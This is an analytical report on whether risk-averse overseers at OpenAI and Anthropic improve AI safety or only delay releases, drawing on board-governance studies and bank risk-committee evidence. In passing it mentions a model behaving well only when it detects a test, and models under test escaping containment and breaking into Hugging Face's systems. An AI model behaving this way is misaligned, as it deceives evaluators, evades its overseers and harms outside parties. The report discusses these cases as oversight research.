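# Does conservative oversight make AI developers safer or merely slower?

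## What is conservative oversight, and how could one tell safer from slower?

OpenAI and Anthropic, which make the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, are unusual businesses because a body with a public mission sits above each company's board of directors and chooses all or most of its members. In July 2026 both companies appointed people from finance to their governing bodies. Anthropic (2026) announced that Ben Bernanke, who chaired the US Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis, had joined its Long-Term Benefit Trust. OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince, the chief executives of the banks Nubank and BNY, to the boards of both its nonprofit and its business, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of lawyers and policy advocates that tracks OpenAI's promises to regulators. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, had joined OpenAI's board two years earlier.

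Conservative oversight means supervision by people like these, whom a company picks for their stability, their record in established institutions and their aversion to risk. "Conservative" here does not refer to party politics. This is also an outsider's reading of the appointments, since Anthropic presented Bernanke as an expert on how economies react to disruption and did not say he was there to slow the company down. Such overseers might reduce the harm that AI systems do, or they might only delay products. The caution that holds back a risky product might also hold back safety research and employees who criticise their own company. These outcomes are hard to tell apart from outside, because a safer company and a merely slower one may both release fewer models.

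### Who can stop what

A corporation's board of directors selects the chief executive and supervises the managers, who run the company from day to day. Stockholders normally elect the directors, and can remove or sue them. A board committee is a small group of directors to which the board assigns one subject, such as audit or safety. A trustee holds property under the terms of a trust document. At Anthropic, that property is a share with special voting rights. In this report, an "overseer" is anyone outside day-to-day management with the power to question, delay, stop or replace the managers, including directors, stockholders, trustees and regulators.

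An overseer can have four powers: to be informed, to delay a decision, to forbid it, and to replace the managers who made it. Some overseers may be able to replace managers but not to delay or forbid their decisions. Replacement is the most drastic power and also the clumsiest, because a company can release a model in an afternoon but needs weeks to find a new chief executive.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee started with little more than the first power. When OpenAI (2024) announced it in May 2024, the committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Chief executive Sam Altman was one of the four directors who led it, and five of OpenAI's technical and policy staff were also members. That September, OpenAI made the committee independent, with Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, as its head and without Altman (*An update on our safety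 & security practices*, 2024). Company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. Together with the full board, it could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

The larger change came in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the restructuring in return for 20 concessions, by Not For Private Gain's count. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can still appoint and remove every director of the corporation. The committee became part of the Foundation's board, with a contractual right to approve the corporation's actions on safety and security, so it can now forbid a release as well as delay one. Stokel-Walker (2026) points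 out in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the committee can require changes, up to and including a halt to a release, even for a model that meets the company's own safety thresholds.

Another of the concessions requires the corporation's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission on safety and security matters, not the financial interests of stockholders. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of the work people do) benefits all of humanity.

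These powers have limits. An internal Safety Advisory Group first makes a recommendation, then Altman or a delegate decides whether the model is safe enough, and the committee intervenes only if it chooses to. The committee cannot dismiss Altman; only the corporation's board can. The Foundation can replace that board, but the two boards have nearly the same members. Outsiders also do not know what "safety and security" covers, because OpenAI has not published the contract that defines the committee's right of approval. Not For Private Gain could not establish, for instance, whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

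Anthropic's trust has nearly the opposite powers. It can replace directors but cannot directly delay or forbid anything. The trust has five seats, and the trustees own no stake in the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, the trust holds a single special share that carries no claim on profits but lets it elect and remove a majority of the board, currently four of seven directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, under the same filing, the trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. A trustee who thinks a model too dangerous to release must therefore persuade the directors, or help to replace them with others who will overrule the chief executive. It is also unclear whether the decision to release would reach the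 board. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate for managers to defer to it.

The trust is better placed to get information. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped draft the arrangement as Anthropic's outside lawyers, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trustees may request any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company may withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' confidential data. It must also warn the trust before certain major steps. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026), these include transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

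Three other groups can check the trust:

- Anthropic's seven founders jointly hold one share that carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, which normally lets them elect the three directors whom the trust does not choose.
- Employees can settle some disputes. One of the trust's four directors has a "designated" seat. If the trust names someone to that seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and send the decision to a staff vote, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), relaying TechCrunch.
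- A supermajority of stockholders can change or end the trust without the trustees' consent. The reported threshold is 85%, but the trust agreement, where such a rule would presumably sit, was not public when loops looked for it in October 2026.

Jesse Fried, a professor at Harvard Law School, calls the stockholder vote a kill switch. Interviewed for *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), he predicted that trustees would back off before investors used it. If he is right, the trust has less power in practice than it has formally. But he said this in June 2026, before the founders received their special share. If the 85% refers to all votes, and the share sale left the rule unchanged, outside investors can no longer reach 85% without the founders.

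### Two kinds of caution

An overseer's legal powers do not determine what the overseer will use them for. A cautious overseer may fear scandal, lawsuits, leaks, losses or upheaval at the company, which is caution about the institution. Or the overseer may fear the damage that AI systems could do to people outside the company, which is caution about AI harm.

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it gave an economic reason to expect stockholders' interests to differ from the public's. Customers, workers and suppliers deal with a company directly, so they can bargain over the costs it imposes on them. The general public has no contract with the company and cannot. Economists call costs that fall on such third parties externalities, and Anthropic's examples include factory pollution and the risk that banks pose to the financial system. A director who answers only to stockholders has reason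 to care about an externality to the extent that it costs the company money through fines, lawsuits or lost customers.

Harm to users often hurts the company too. OpenAI, for example, faces wrongful-death suits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to self-harm. If tests showed that a new chatbot encourages suicidal teenagers to harm themselves, a director who cares only about the company's legal bills and one who cares only about the teenagers would both vote to hold it back.

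Suppose a company's researchers find that a model already on sale behaves well when it detects a test and worse otherwise. If they publish the finding, rival developers can check their own models for the same fault and regulators can design better tests, but plaintiffs can also use it as evidence and journalists can report it. Caution about AI harm therefore favours publishing the finding, while caution about harm to the company favours keeping it secret. The two kinds of caution also differ over the worst accidents. A company can lose no more than everything it has, so an accident ten times worse than one that would bankrupt it is no worse for the company.

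It is unclear which kind of caution a career in finance teaches. A central banker has to worry about the damage that banks do to everybody else, which is close to caution about AI harm, whereas a bank's chief executive is responsible first for the bank. Neither kind guarantees that a person will recognize the dangers peculiar to AI. After reading Anthropic's filing closely, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

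OpenAI's mission-only rule is an attempt to write caution about AI harm into law. Anthropic's directors have more latitude because they must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its public purpose. OpenAI's directors can't consider stockholders' profits under the mission-only rule, but a director who sincerely believes that humanity needs OpenAI to succeed can still protect the company's reputation in the name of the mission.

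### Four possible results

A safety outcome is a change in the number or severity of harms. New committees, longer reviews and postponed launches are not safety outcomes. If we consider speed and harm separately, conservative oversight could have four relevant results.

| Result | Releases | Harms | Evidence that would point to it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safer and slower | Later | Fewer or milder | Delays lead to fixes, and incidents then fall by more than at similar companies |
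| Slower only | Later | Unchanged | Models come out after a delay much as they went in, and incidents follow the same course as elsewhere |
| Safer without being slower | On time | Fewer or milder | Incidents fall while the wait between a finished model and its release stays the same |
| Slower while less safe | Later | More or worse | Waits lengthen while serious incidents increase, perhaps after safety staff leave or findings go unpublished |

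Overseers may also change nothing at all, and a study has to rule that out before it credits them with anything.

The last row has a precedent outside AI, which Gioino takes from a paper by Fried and Idan Reiter. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. Unilever overrode them the next year and gave the partner the permanent right to sell in Israel and the territories it controls, the outcome the directors had set out to prevent. Fried thinks a structure like Anthropic's can also slow a company down even when it works as intended, because managers need more people to agree.

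The table's first two rows differ in what happens during the delay. Extra weeks reduce harm if someone uses them to run a test, repair a fault or warn the people at risk. Kolter has testified that his committee formally asked for two delays, but OpenAI has not disclosed what changed as a result, so nobody outside the company can tell which row those delays belong in.

A before-and-after comparison at one company is weak evidence, because models and their uses change so quickly. Researchers prefer difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in a group affected by a rule with the change in a group that was not. If serious incidents fell from ten a year to eight at companies with cautious overseers, and rose from ten to fourteen at companies without them, the estimated effect would be (8 − 10) − (14 − 10) = −6, or six fewer incidents a year. The estimate is reliable only if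 both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. That assumption is doubtful here, because a company may recruit respectable overseers just when it is in trouble or, as Anthropic was in July 2026, preparing to sell shares to the public.

### Why nobody can count catastrophes

The harms that matter most in this debate are disasters that no AI developer has yet caused, and their absence so far is weak evidence that the risk is low. If five developers each operated for three years without a disaster, that record would still be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a risk of 18% per company per year. At that risk, the chance of no disaster in fifteen company-years is (1 − 0.18)^15, or about one in twenty.

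Comparing two styles of oversight is harder still. If good overseers halved a company's yearly risk of catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%, a study would need roughly 5,000 company-years under each style to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. About 75 catastrophes would occur across the two groups.

Studies use lesser incidents as stand-ins for catastrophes: large losses at banks, outages and accidents at power utilities, security failures at AI companies. A stand-in is informative if it has the same causes a catastrophe would have. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI called this a potential "warning shot" for loss of control. The event is a reasonable stand-in for a worse escape, because the same failures of containment and monitoring could produce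 one. A rude chatbot reply that makes the news is a poor stand-in, but overseers who are cautious mainly to protect the institution may work hardest on preventing incidents that reach the newspapers. The number of incidents would then fall without reducing the risk of a disaster.

Incident counts also depend on how well a company detects incidents. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were behind the attack, and only after Hugging Face had made it public. A company with better oversight would have caught the attack sooner and might well have recorded several smaller incidents before it, which would make that company look more dangerous in a simple tally. A useful study therefore has to record how severe each incident was, what caused it and who found it.

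## By what mechanisms could cautious overseers help or harm safety?

Catastrophes are too rare to provide useful statistics, so arguments about cautious overseers rely heavily on mechanisms, the steps by which a director's caution would change what an AI company releases. Caution could plausibly help or harm safety. Most of the plausible mechanisms depend on whether the overseer can tell a dangerous release from a safe one, and on who supplies the information for that judgment.

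### The case for caution

Managers who have spent a year and a lot of money on a model want to release it. They often own shares in the company and may have promised customers a release date. These pressures give even honest managers a reason to interpret an ambiguous test result favorably. An overseer with no stake in the launch has less reason to do so. Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's mission-only rule are both meant to provide that kind of detachment.

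Delay also gives developers more time for testing, which matters most for rare faults. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions in one conversation out of 10,000. Testers have about a 10% chance of seeing the fault if they run 1,000 conversations and about a 95% chance if they run 30,000. Computers can run these tests quickly, but outside experts need longer to probe a model by hand. Engineers need longer still to retrain it and check that the repair has not broken something else.

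A company can also undo the mistake of holding back a model more easily than the mistake of releasing one. It can release a delayed model a month later, but it cannot retrieve weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that it has published for anyone to download, or reverse an attack that somebody carried out with the model's help. If an unnecessary delay lasts a few weeks and the harm from a mistaken release may be permanent, an overseer should accept many such delays to avoid one such release.

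Finally, the prospect of review can change what staff do beforehand. If a team at OpenAI expects the Safety and Security Committee to ask how a model behaves under attack, it has a reason to run that test early and fix what it finds. The committee would then seldom need to block anything, and a count of blocked releases would understate its effect. But a committee that approves everything without reading the papers would leave much the same record. Staff may also learn to prepare whatever satisfies the committee, even if it doesn't make the model safer.

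### Caution and skill: an illustration

The simplest objection is that an overseer who cannot tell dangerous models from safe ones will delay both without fixing anything.

Suppose a company prepares 100 releases, of which 10 are dangerous and 90 are safe, and three different people could review them. A balanced reviewer has some skill at telling dangerous releases from safe ones and holds a release only when the signs of danger are fairly strong. A cautious reviewer has the same skill but holds a release on weaker signs. A coin-flipper has no skill and holds a random half of the releases.

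| Reviewer | Dangerous releases caught (of 10) | Dangerous releases missed | Safe releases wrongly held (of 90) | Share of holds that were justified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced | 7 | 3 | 9 | 44% |
| Cautious | 9 | 1 | 27 | 25% |
| Coin-flipper | 5 | 5 | 45 | 10% |
| Cautious, after staff stop reporting problems | about 7 | about 3 | 27 | about 20% |

The balanced and cautious reviewers strike different balances between missing dangerous releases and delaying safe ones. The cautious reviewer catches two more dangerous releases but wrongly holds 18 more safe ones, or nine extra false alarms for each extra catch. That is worthwhile if a dangerous release does more than nine times the harm of a needless delay, as it surely does when the danger is serious. The ratio rises when dangerous releases are rarer. If only one release in 1,000 were dangerous, the cautious reviewer would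 add about 1,000 needless delays for each extra catch. That might still be justified to prevent a catastrophe, but not to keep a chatbot from saying something embarrassing.

The coin-flipper catches fewer dangerous releases than the balanced reviewer and holds up five times as many safe ones. To outsiders, however, it looks the most careful of the three because it holds 50 releases, compared with 36 for the cautious reviewer and 16 for the balanced one. More caution reduces missed dangers but increases false alarms, and only skill and information let a reviewer reduce one without increasing the other.

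Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, gives this a precise form. Imagine that a reviewer assigns every release a score for how dangerous it looks. The scores of the safe releases form one bell curve and those of the dangerous releases form another, further to the right. The sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. A reviewer holds every release that scores above some threshold, and a more cautious reviewer sets the threshold lower. The formula is

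d′ = z(share of dangerous releases caught) − z(share of safe releases wrongly held),

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For the balanced reviewer this is z(0.7) − z(0.1) = 0.52 + 1.28, or about 1.8. For the cautious reviewer it is z(0.9) − z(0.3) = 1.28 + 0.52, which is the same. The coin-flipper's d′ is zero.

Suppose the company's staff get frustrated with the cautious reviewer and stop reporting problems, so that this reviewer's d′ falls to 1.0. If the reviewer still holds 27 safe releases, they catch about 7 dangerous ones instead of 9. The company is then slower than it would be under the balanced reviewer and no safer.

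This result depends on how much information staff withhold. If d′ fell only to 1.5, the cautious reviewer would still catch about 8 dangerous releases. If staff would have withheld information from any reviewer, caution becomes more valuable, since a balanced reviewer with a d′ of 1.0 would catch only about 4. The objection to caution therefore needs evidence that caution itself causes staff to withhold a lot of information.

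Catching a dangerous release also helps only if someone then repairs the fault. Suppose the company has enough engineers to investigate 16 held releases properly. With the balanced reviewer, they can investigate all 16 releases on hold, including the 7 dangerous ones. With the cautious reviewer with full information, 36 releases are on hold, 9 of them dangerous. If the engineers pick 16 at random, they will investigate only 4 of the dangerous ones on average. The other 5 will be released late and unrepaired unless the overseer holds the remaining 20 releases indefinitely. More caution therefore requires more engineers or a good way of deciding what to investigate first.

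The number of dangerous releases an overseer catches is a poor measure of how much it improves safety. Suppose, in the same example, that the prospect of review led staff to repair 4 of the 10 dangerous releases beforehand. The balanced reviewer would then catch about 4 of the remaining 6 and miss about 2. Catches would fall from 7 to about 4, but the company would be safer because misses would fall from 3 to about 2.

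### Why managers might tell a tough board less

The best-known theory of why a tough overseer might learn less is an economic theory about ordinary companies. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005; final version 2007) starts from the fact that a board both advises and monitors the chief executive. In the model, monitoring means taking a decision away from the chief executive. The board does both jobs better when it knows more, and it gets most of its knowledge from the chief executive.

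The model has four steps. Shareholders first choose how independent the board will be. The chief executive then learns which set of projects is worth examining and decides whether to tell the board. The board investigates in the limited time it has, and can identify the best project only if it knows which set to examine. Finally, either the board takes control and imposes its choice, or the chief executive keeps control and hears the board's advice.

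The chief executive prefers a somewhat different project from the one that is best for shareholders, and also values being in charge. Telling the board therefore brings better advice and a greater chance of losing control. In simplified notation, the chief executive tells the board the truth if

A + M ≥ p × b.

Here A is the value of better advice, and M is the benefit of the board being informed when it takes over. On the other side, b is the value the chief executive places on control, and p is the extra chance of losing it once the board has the information. If A and M together were worth 2 and control were worth 40, the chief executive would share the information as long as doing so raised the chance of losing control by no more than five percentage points.

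Independence raises p, because an independent board can overrule the chief executive more easily. A chief executive who values control highly enough will tell the board nothing once its independence passes a certain level. Shareholders may then do better with a "friendly" board, one just lenient enough that the chief executive keeps talking. They may instead prefer a fully independent board that works with poor information. But Adams and Ferreira prove that when the chief executive is often enough the only person who knows the relevant facts, shareholders always do better with a board the chief executive will talk to.

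An AI developer fits the theory's assumptions fairly well. The people who trained a model know far more about it than a trustee who attends occasional meetings, and they have more to fear from being candid with a cautious overseer who holds 36 releases in 100 than with one who holds 16. Taken literally, the theory implies that overseers should be friendlier than Bernanke or a retired general may turn out to be.

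There are reasons not to take Adams and Ferreira's model so literally. It measures success by shareholders' returns, and a lenient board that maximises profit may let through risks that fall on everyone else. It also assumes that only the chief executive has inside information to share. An AI company employs hundreds of people who know about a system's faults, and some of them would like its release delayed. A safety researcher whose manager ignores a warning may have no one worth telling until there is a cautious overseer. Caution could then raise d′ instead of lowering it, provided that such employees can reach the overseer directly.

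In the model, one way to keep an overseer both tough and informed is to give advising and monitoring to different bodies, as Germany does with its management and supervisory boards. The chief executive can then speak freely to the advisers, who have no power to interfere, and shareholders can make the supervisors as independent as they like. But the supervisors don't hear what the chief executive tells the advisers. If they learn the facts by themselves only 40% of the time, then in the model a chief executive who dislikes interference will face only 40% of the ideal amount of it. Adams and Ferreira find that shareholders prefer this arrangement to a friendly single board only when chief executives value control very highly.

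OpenAI and Anthropic have each partly separated the people who advise managers from those who monitor them. Anthropic's trust is separate from the board that works with management. At OpenAI, the two boards share members, so a manager who confides in an adviser is usually confiding in a monitor too.

Another remedy is to make the overseer less dependent on what managers choose to say. Adams and Ferreira give the example of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law passed in 2002 after the Enron accounting scandal, which made chief executives certify their companies' financial statements. Similar measures at an AI company would include reports from outside testers and a rule that serious incidents be reported directly to the overseer. A right to ask questions is weaker because, as Adams and Ferreira point out, directors spend too little time at a company to know what information they need. The same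 problem could make the right of Anthropic's trustees to request documents less useful.

The board's advice to the chief executive can suffer too. In the model, when the two want different things, the board shades its advice to pull the chief executive towards its own view. The chief executive expects this and discounts the advice, and so learns only roughly what the board knows. A trustee with a reputation for seeing danger everywhere could have real warnings discounted in the same way.

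### What studies of ordinary boards have found

Several studies test parts of this theory on listed companies. Most examine independent directors, who have no job at the company or other close tie to it. Independent directors may not be cautious, so the studies are better evidence about outside overseers than about cautious ones.

How easily overseers can learn about a company seems to matter a great deal. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When are outside directors effective?*, found that when US regulations obliged some companies to add outside directors, performance improved where outsiders could easily learn about the business and worsened where this was hard. Because the regulations forced the change, the results are less likely to reflect successful companies attracting a certain kind of director. AI developers are probably hard for outsiders to learn about, though less so for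 Kolter, who works on machine learning, than for a banker.

Overseers' knowledge of the particular company is also valuable, and general competence may not replace it. In 2002 the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq set out to require that independent directors make up a majority of every listed company's board. Some firms had to replace insiders, while others could keep the same people and reclassify them as independent, for instance because a former employee had left at least three years earlier. *Revisiting board independence mandates* (Bowen and Taillard, 2025) compared the two groups, whose profitability had followed parallel paths before the mandate. Relative to the firms that could reclassify directors, those that had to replace them lost 2.7 percentage points of return on assets (profit as a share of what a company owns). Their overheads rose and their labour productivity fell. The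 new directors were also more likely to join committees that monitor managers, which Bowen and Taillard interpret as a shift from advising to monitoring.

Neither study measured accidents or harm to the public, and a company might well become less profitable because its directors stopped it from doing something dangerous. The studies are relevant to AI only because they found that outsiders perform worse when they know less about the business, and that a rule removing insiders can remove useful knowledge.

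*The costs of intense board monitoring* (Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2011) is the study closest to the question of harsh monitoring. It examines large, medium and small US companies in the S&P 1500 index from 1998 to 2006. It classes a board as monitoring intensely if most of its independent directors sat on at least two of its three monitoring committees (audit, pay and nominations). By the usual standards, these boards monitored well. They were more likely to replace a chief executive after poor results, they overpaid chief executives less, and their companies reported earnings more reliably.

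The same companies made worse acquisitions and took longer to complete them. They spent less on research and development, and their patents were of lower quality. Their market value was also lower relative to their assets, which suggests that the harm outweighed the benefits on average. The losses were largest at the companies that most needed advice. Faleye and colleagues attribute the decline in innovation to a loss of board support. Experiments often fail, so a chief executive who doubts that the board will forgive a failure chooses routine, fairly safe projects instead.

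Two features of the study weaken its application to AI. First, it measures the intensity of monitoring by how many committees directors sit on, and a director on two committees may be short of time rather than especially strict. A 2009 working paper on the same question refers to overwork in its title, *Killing the Goose that Lays the Golden Egg? The Costs of Overburdened Independent Directors*. If overwork is the problem, an AI company that gave strict overseers enough staff and time could avoid the loss of innovation. Second, companies choose how to fill their committees, and a firm with fading prospects might both invite closer monitoring and innovate less. In a survey of research on boards, Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach warn that many such studies reflect both how firms select directors and what the directors then do, and that the two are hard to separate.

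Studies that use changes in regulation to reduce that problem find a milder effect on research. *Independent boards and innovation* (Balsmeier, Fleming and Manso, 2017) followed companies that moved to independent boards after such changes. These companies obtained more patents, and their patents received more citations in total. But the companies concentrated on crowded and familiar areas of technology, and the extra citations went mainly to incremental patents in the middle of the citation range. The numbers of uncited and very highly cited patents did not change significantly. We would expect risky research to produce patents at those two extremes, because it usually fails and occasionally succeeds spectacularly. Risky research therefore became a smaller share of the total, though the amount of it did not clearly fall.

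Other work suggests that companies spend more on research under stronger oversight. Ahmad and Kowalewski (2021) used a difference-in-differences comparison across 40 countries and found that firms invested more in research and development after governance reforms. Rules requiring independent boards and independent audit committees had the larger effects, and high-technology and health companies responded most. This need not contradict the evidence that oversight makes companies more cautious, because a company can spend more on research while choosing safer projects. *The board of directors and firm innovation*, a meta-analysis of 96 studies from 1988 to 2018, found that the link between boards and innovation varied with the sample, the method, and whether researchers measured inputs such as spending or outputs such as patents.

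The general evidence gives moderate support to the idea that independent overseers shift research towards familiar areas. It also gives some support to the stronger idea that heavy monitoring reduces research, if one sets aside the doubts about what the measure captures. It does not support the unqualified claim that independent overseers stifle innovation.

### Is safety research the kind of work that such boards discourage?

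Some safety research closely resembles the exploratory work in these studies. Interpretability researchers try to work out from a model's internal computations why it behaves as it does, and they may spend a year on a method that fails. Others train a small model to deceive so they can learn how to detect deception. The results are hard to predict, and a successful experiment gives the company proof that a model like its own can be made to lie. An overseer who worries mainly about the institution might see only the expense and the potential bad publicity. The mechanism that Faleye and colleagues describe would apply here with little change, so managers who do not expect forgiveness for failed or embarrassing experiments would propose fewer of them.

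Cautious overseers might, however, treat safety research differently from commercial projects. The boards in these studies were judging projects meant to earn money, and an overseer who dislikes risk has a reason to cut a gamble on a new product. Safety research is meant to reduce risk, so a former bank executive may see it as the equivalent of a bank's risk department, which a sensible bank does not close to save money. The findings on intense monitoring give this view some support, because those boards obtained more reliable financial accounts even as innovation declined. A board that insists on accurate earnings figures might also insist on accurate safety evaluations.

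The reply is most convincing for work that resembles auditing. A test of whether a model will help someone build a weapon has a clear purpose, a result non-specialists can understand, and an obvious role in deciding whether to release the model. Open-ended research has none of these advantages, and directors could cut it while believing they had protected safety. If AI developers follow the pattern Balsmeier and colleagues found in patents, cautious oversight would lead to more and better versions of familiar tests but would barely change the amount of unusual research.

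Such a shift would still help with known dangers, but it would do less about unfamiliar ones, since nobody can write a test for a fault that no researcher has thought of. In the terms of the worked example, routine testing uses the sensitivity a reviewer already has, while exploratory research is one of the main ways to raise it. An overseer who cut exploratory work could therefore look effective for several years, until models began to fail in ways that existing tests do not cover.

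To tell whether a developer's overseers favor routine evaluation or open-ended research, a researcher would need to know how the developer divided its safety budget and staff hours between the two before and after the overseers arrived. Total safety spending would not be enough, because it could rise while spending on open-ended research fell.

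## Did risk committees make banks safer?

Most studies of ordinary boards measure profits or patents, which are poor guides to harm. Banks offer a closer test because US law has required large banks to adopt a form of cautious oversight, and economists can check how the banks' risk changed afterwards. A board risk committee is a group of directors who oversee how a firm measures and limits its risks. A chief risk officer is the executive who runs the firm's risk management and usually reports to that committee.

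According to the best evidence, banks became no safer when the law forced them to set up risk committees. Banks with powerful risk officers and expert committees did suffer smaller losses, but it is unclear how much of the difference was due to the oversight and how much to the kind of bank that chooses it.

### Why Congress required risk committees

A bank's shareholders can gain from risks that are bad for everyone else. The legal scholar Wishnick, in *The Federal Reserve’s Risk Committee Regime* (2026), gives three reasons:

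- Bank failures spread. Depositors who see one bank fail may withdraw their money from others, and a failing bank that sells assets in a hurry lowers the price of similar assets elsewhere.
- Federal deposit insurance pays for some of the losses, which weakens the incentive to avoid them.
- The Federal Reserve (the Fed) tends to support the largest banks when they get into trouble.

Shareholders therefore keep the profits from a successful gamble but bear only part of the loss from a failed one. Their incentive to gamble grows as the bank approaches insolvency, because they have little left to lose and a reckless bet may be their only chance of recovery.

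After the 2008 financial crisis, one bill in Congress would have required risk committees at listed companies in every industry, mainly to protect shareholders. Another, from Senator Christopher Dodd, covered only large financial firms and was meant to protect the financial system. The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 mostly followed Dodd's approach. It required a risk committee at every listed bank holding company (a company that controls one or more banks) with at least $10 billion in assets.

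Holding companies with at least $50 billion also had to have a chief risk officer. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) points out that this requirement came from the Fed's rules implementing the Act, not from the Act itself. The committee had to be separate from the board's other committees, meet at least quarterly, and have an independent chair and at least one member with experience in risk management. The risk officer had to report directly to both the committee and the chief executive. Banks had until 2015 to comply, and in 2018 Congress raised the threshold for committees to $50 billion.

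Legislators had little evidence that compulsory risk committees would make banks more stable. In *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (March 2026), Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues say they know of no study or economic theory from before the Act that showed this.

### What happened at the banks that had to comply

Comparing banks that have risk committees with banks that don't is misleading because the two groups differ in other ways. In 2006, the banks with committees were much larger, ran more complicated businesses and had less capital to absorb losses. Dodd-Frank created a natural experiment by requiring some banks to set up committees that their directors hadn't chosen to have.

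The size thresholds make two comparisons possible. Balasubramanyan and colleagues found 52 banks that were above $10 billion both when the Act passed and when the Fed later measured them. Of these, 38 already had a risk committee and 14 did not. The Act's other provisions, such as stress tests, applied to both groups, so their effects should roughly cancel out in a difference-in-differences comparison.

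The other comparison includes only banks near the threshold, with assets between $3 billion and $17 billion. A bank with $11 billion is much like a bank with $9 billion, except that the law required only the larger one to have a committee. If committees reduce risk, risk should drop suddenly at $10 billion. Economists call this method regression discontinuity.

The study's main measure of risk is volatility, or how much a bank's share price moves from day to day. Another is tail risk, the average fall in the share price on the worst 5% of trading days, about 13 days a year. Volatility fell a great deal in both groups after the law. It fell slightly more at the banks that already had committees, the opposite of what the law's supporters would have predicted. There was also no clear drop at the $10 billion threshold.

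The same four economists published a longer version in 2024, with data up to 2018 and five measures of risk, and summarised it in *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. They ran 120 variations of the two comparisons. A compulsory committee or risk officer was associated with significantly lower risk in 3% of them, about what chance alone would produce, and with significantly higher risk in 14%. In the other 83%, there was no significant difference.

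In the 2019 version, volatility at banks that had to appoint a risk officer was higher than would be expected from the comparison group, by 23% of the typical level. But only four banks had to appoint one, while 19 already had one. Those 19 had also been through larger swings during the financial crisis, so their volatility had further to fall afterwards, which would make the other four look worse by comparison. When Balasubramanyan and colleagues left out 2008 and 2009, the increase was no longer significant. The result is therefore weak evidence that compulsory risk officers make banks more dangerous.

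Stulz and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about committees using data from 2003 to 2018. At large banks that introduced a committee in 2010 or later, no measure of risk, loan losses or performance changed significantly.

Risk committees may still be useful. Fourteen banks is a small group, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed. The banks without a committee in 2010 were also probably the ones that needed one least. Stulz and colleagues argue that a bank which mainly makes ordinary loans can judge its risks from its accounts, which the board's audit committee already checks. A bank that trades derivatives (contracts whose value depends on other prices) needs forward-looking estimates of what it could lose. No standard rulebook governs those estimates, so somebody has to check that they are reliable. On this view, most boards with good reason to create a committee had done so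 before Congress required it.

It is also unclear how many banks formed a risk committee only because Dodd-Frank required it. By 2018, 54% of the listed banks with less than $10 billion in assets had one, even though the law did not require them to. Some of the larger banks would presumably have formed one without the law too.

Banks became less risky after 2010, partly because the crisis ended. But volatility was lower after the law even when Balasubramanyan and colleagues excluded the crisis years from their committee comparisons. Other parts of the regulation may explain the drop. Yilmaz (2023) studied the reverse change, a 2018 law that relaxed the oversight of large banks. The affected banks became riskier, both individually and for the financial system as a whole. They also became more profitable and spent less on compliance. The data run to the first quarter of 2020, when the pandemic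 hit bank shares, which might account for some of the increase in risk. Still, this is some evidence that outside regulation restrained banks, while the compulsory committees added little detectable restraint.

### Committees that banks chose for themselves

Voluntary committees have a mixed record. In 2006, 24 of the 61 large banks that Stulz and colleagues studied had one. After allowing for differences such as size, complexity and capital, these banks' shares were as volatile as the others' during 2007 and 2008, their worst days were as bad, their borrowers defaulted as often, and their return on assets was lower. The comparison rests on only 77 yearly observations, so it could miss a moderate benefit. But it covers the worst banking crisis in decades, when a risk committee ought to matter most.

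The results for 2003 to 2018 are more favourable to voluntary committees, especially expert ones.

| When a large bank introduced its committee | What went with having a committee | What went with more risk expertise on the committee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2010, so voluntarily | Lower tail risk, but higher volatility and lower returns to shareholders | Fewer bad loans and better returns for the risk taken |
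| In 2010 or later, after Dodd-Frank | No significant change | Higher loan losses and higher profits |

A bank can have lower tail risk than another bank and still have higher volatility. Suppose one bank's shares rise or fall by 2% on most days and fall by 4% on the worst 5% of days. Another bank's shares rise or fall by 1% on most days and fall by 7% on the worst 5%. The first bank has higher volatility (about 2.1%, against 1.8%) but much lower tail risk, so anyone worried about disasters would prefer it.

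Raising the share of committee members with risk expertise from none to half was associated with a fall in bad loans equal to 0.25% of the bank's assets, compared with an average of about 0.5% for banks with a committee in 2006. However, the definition of expertise is generous. It includes an MBA or a master's degree in finance, as well as experience on another company's risk committee or as its finance chief or treasurer.

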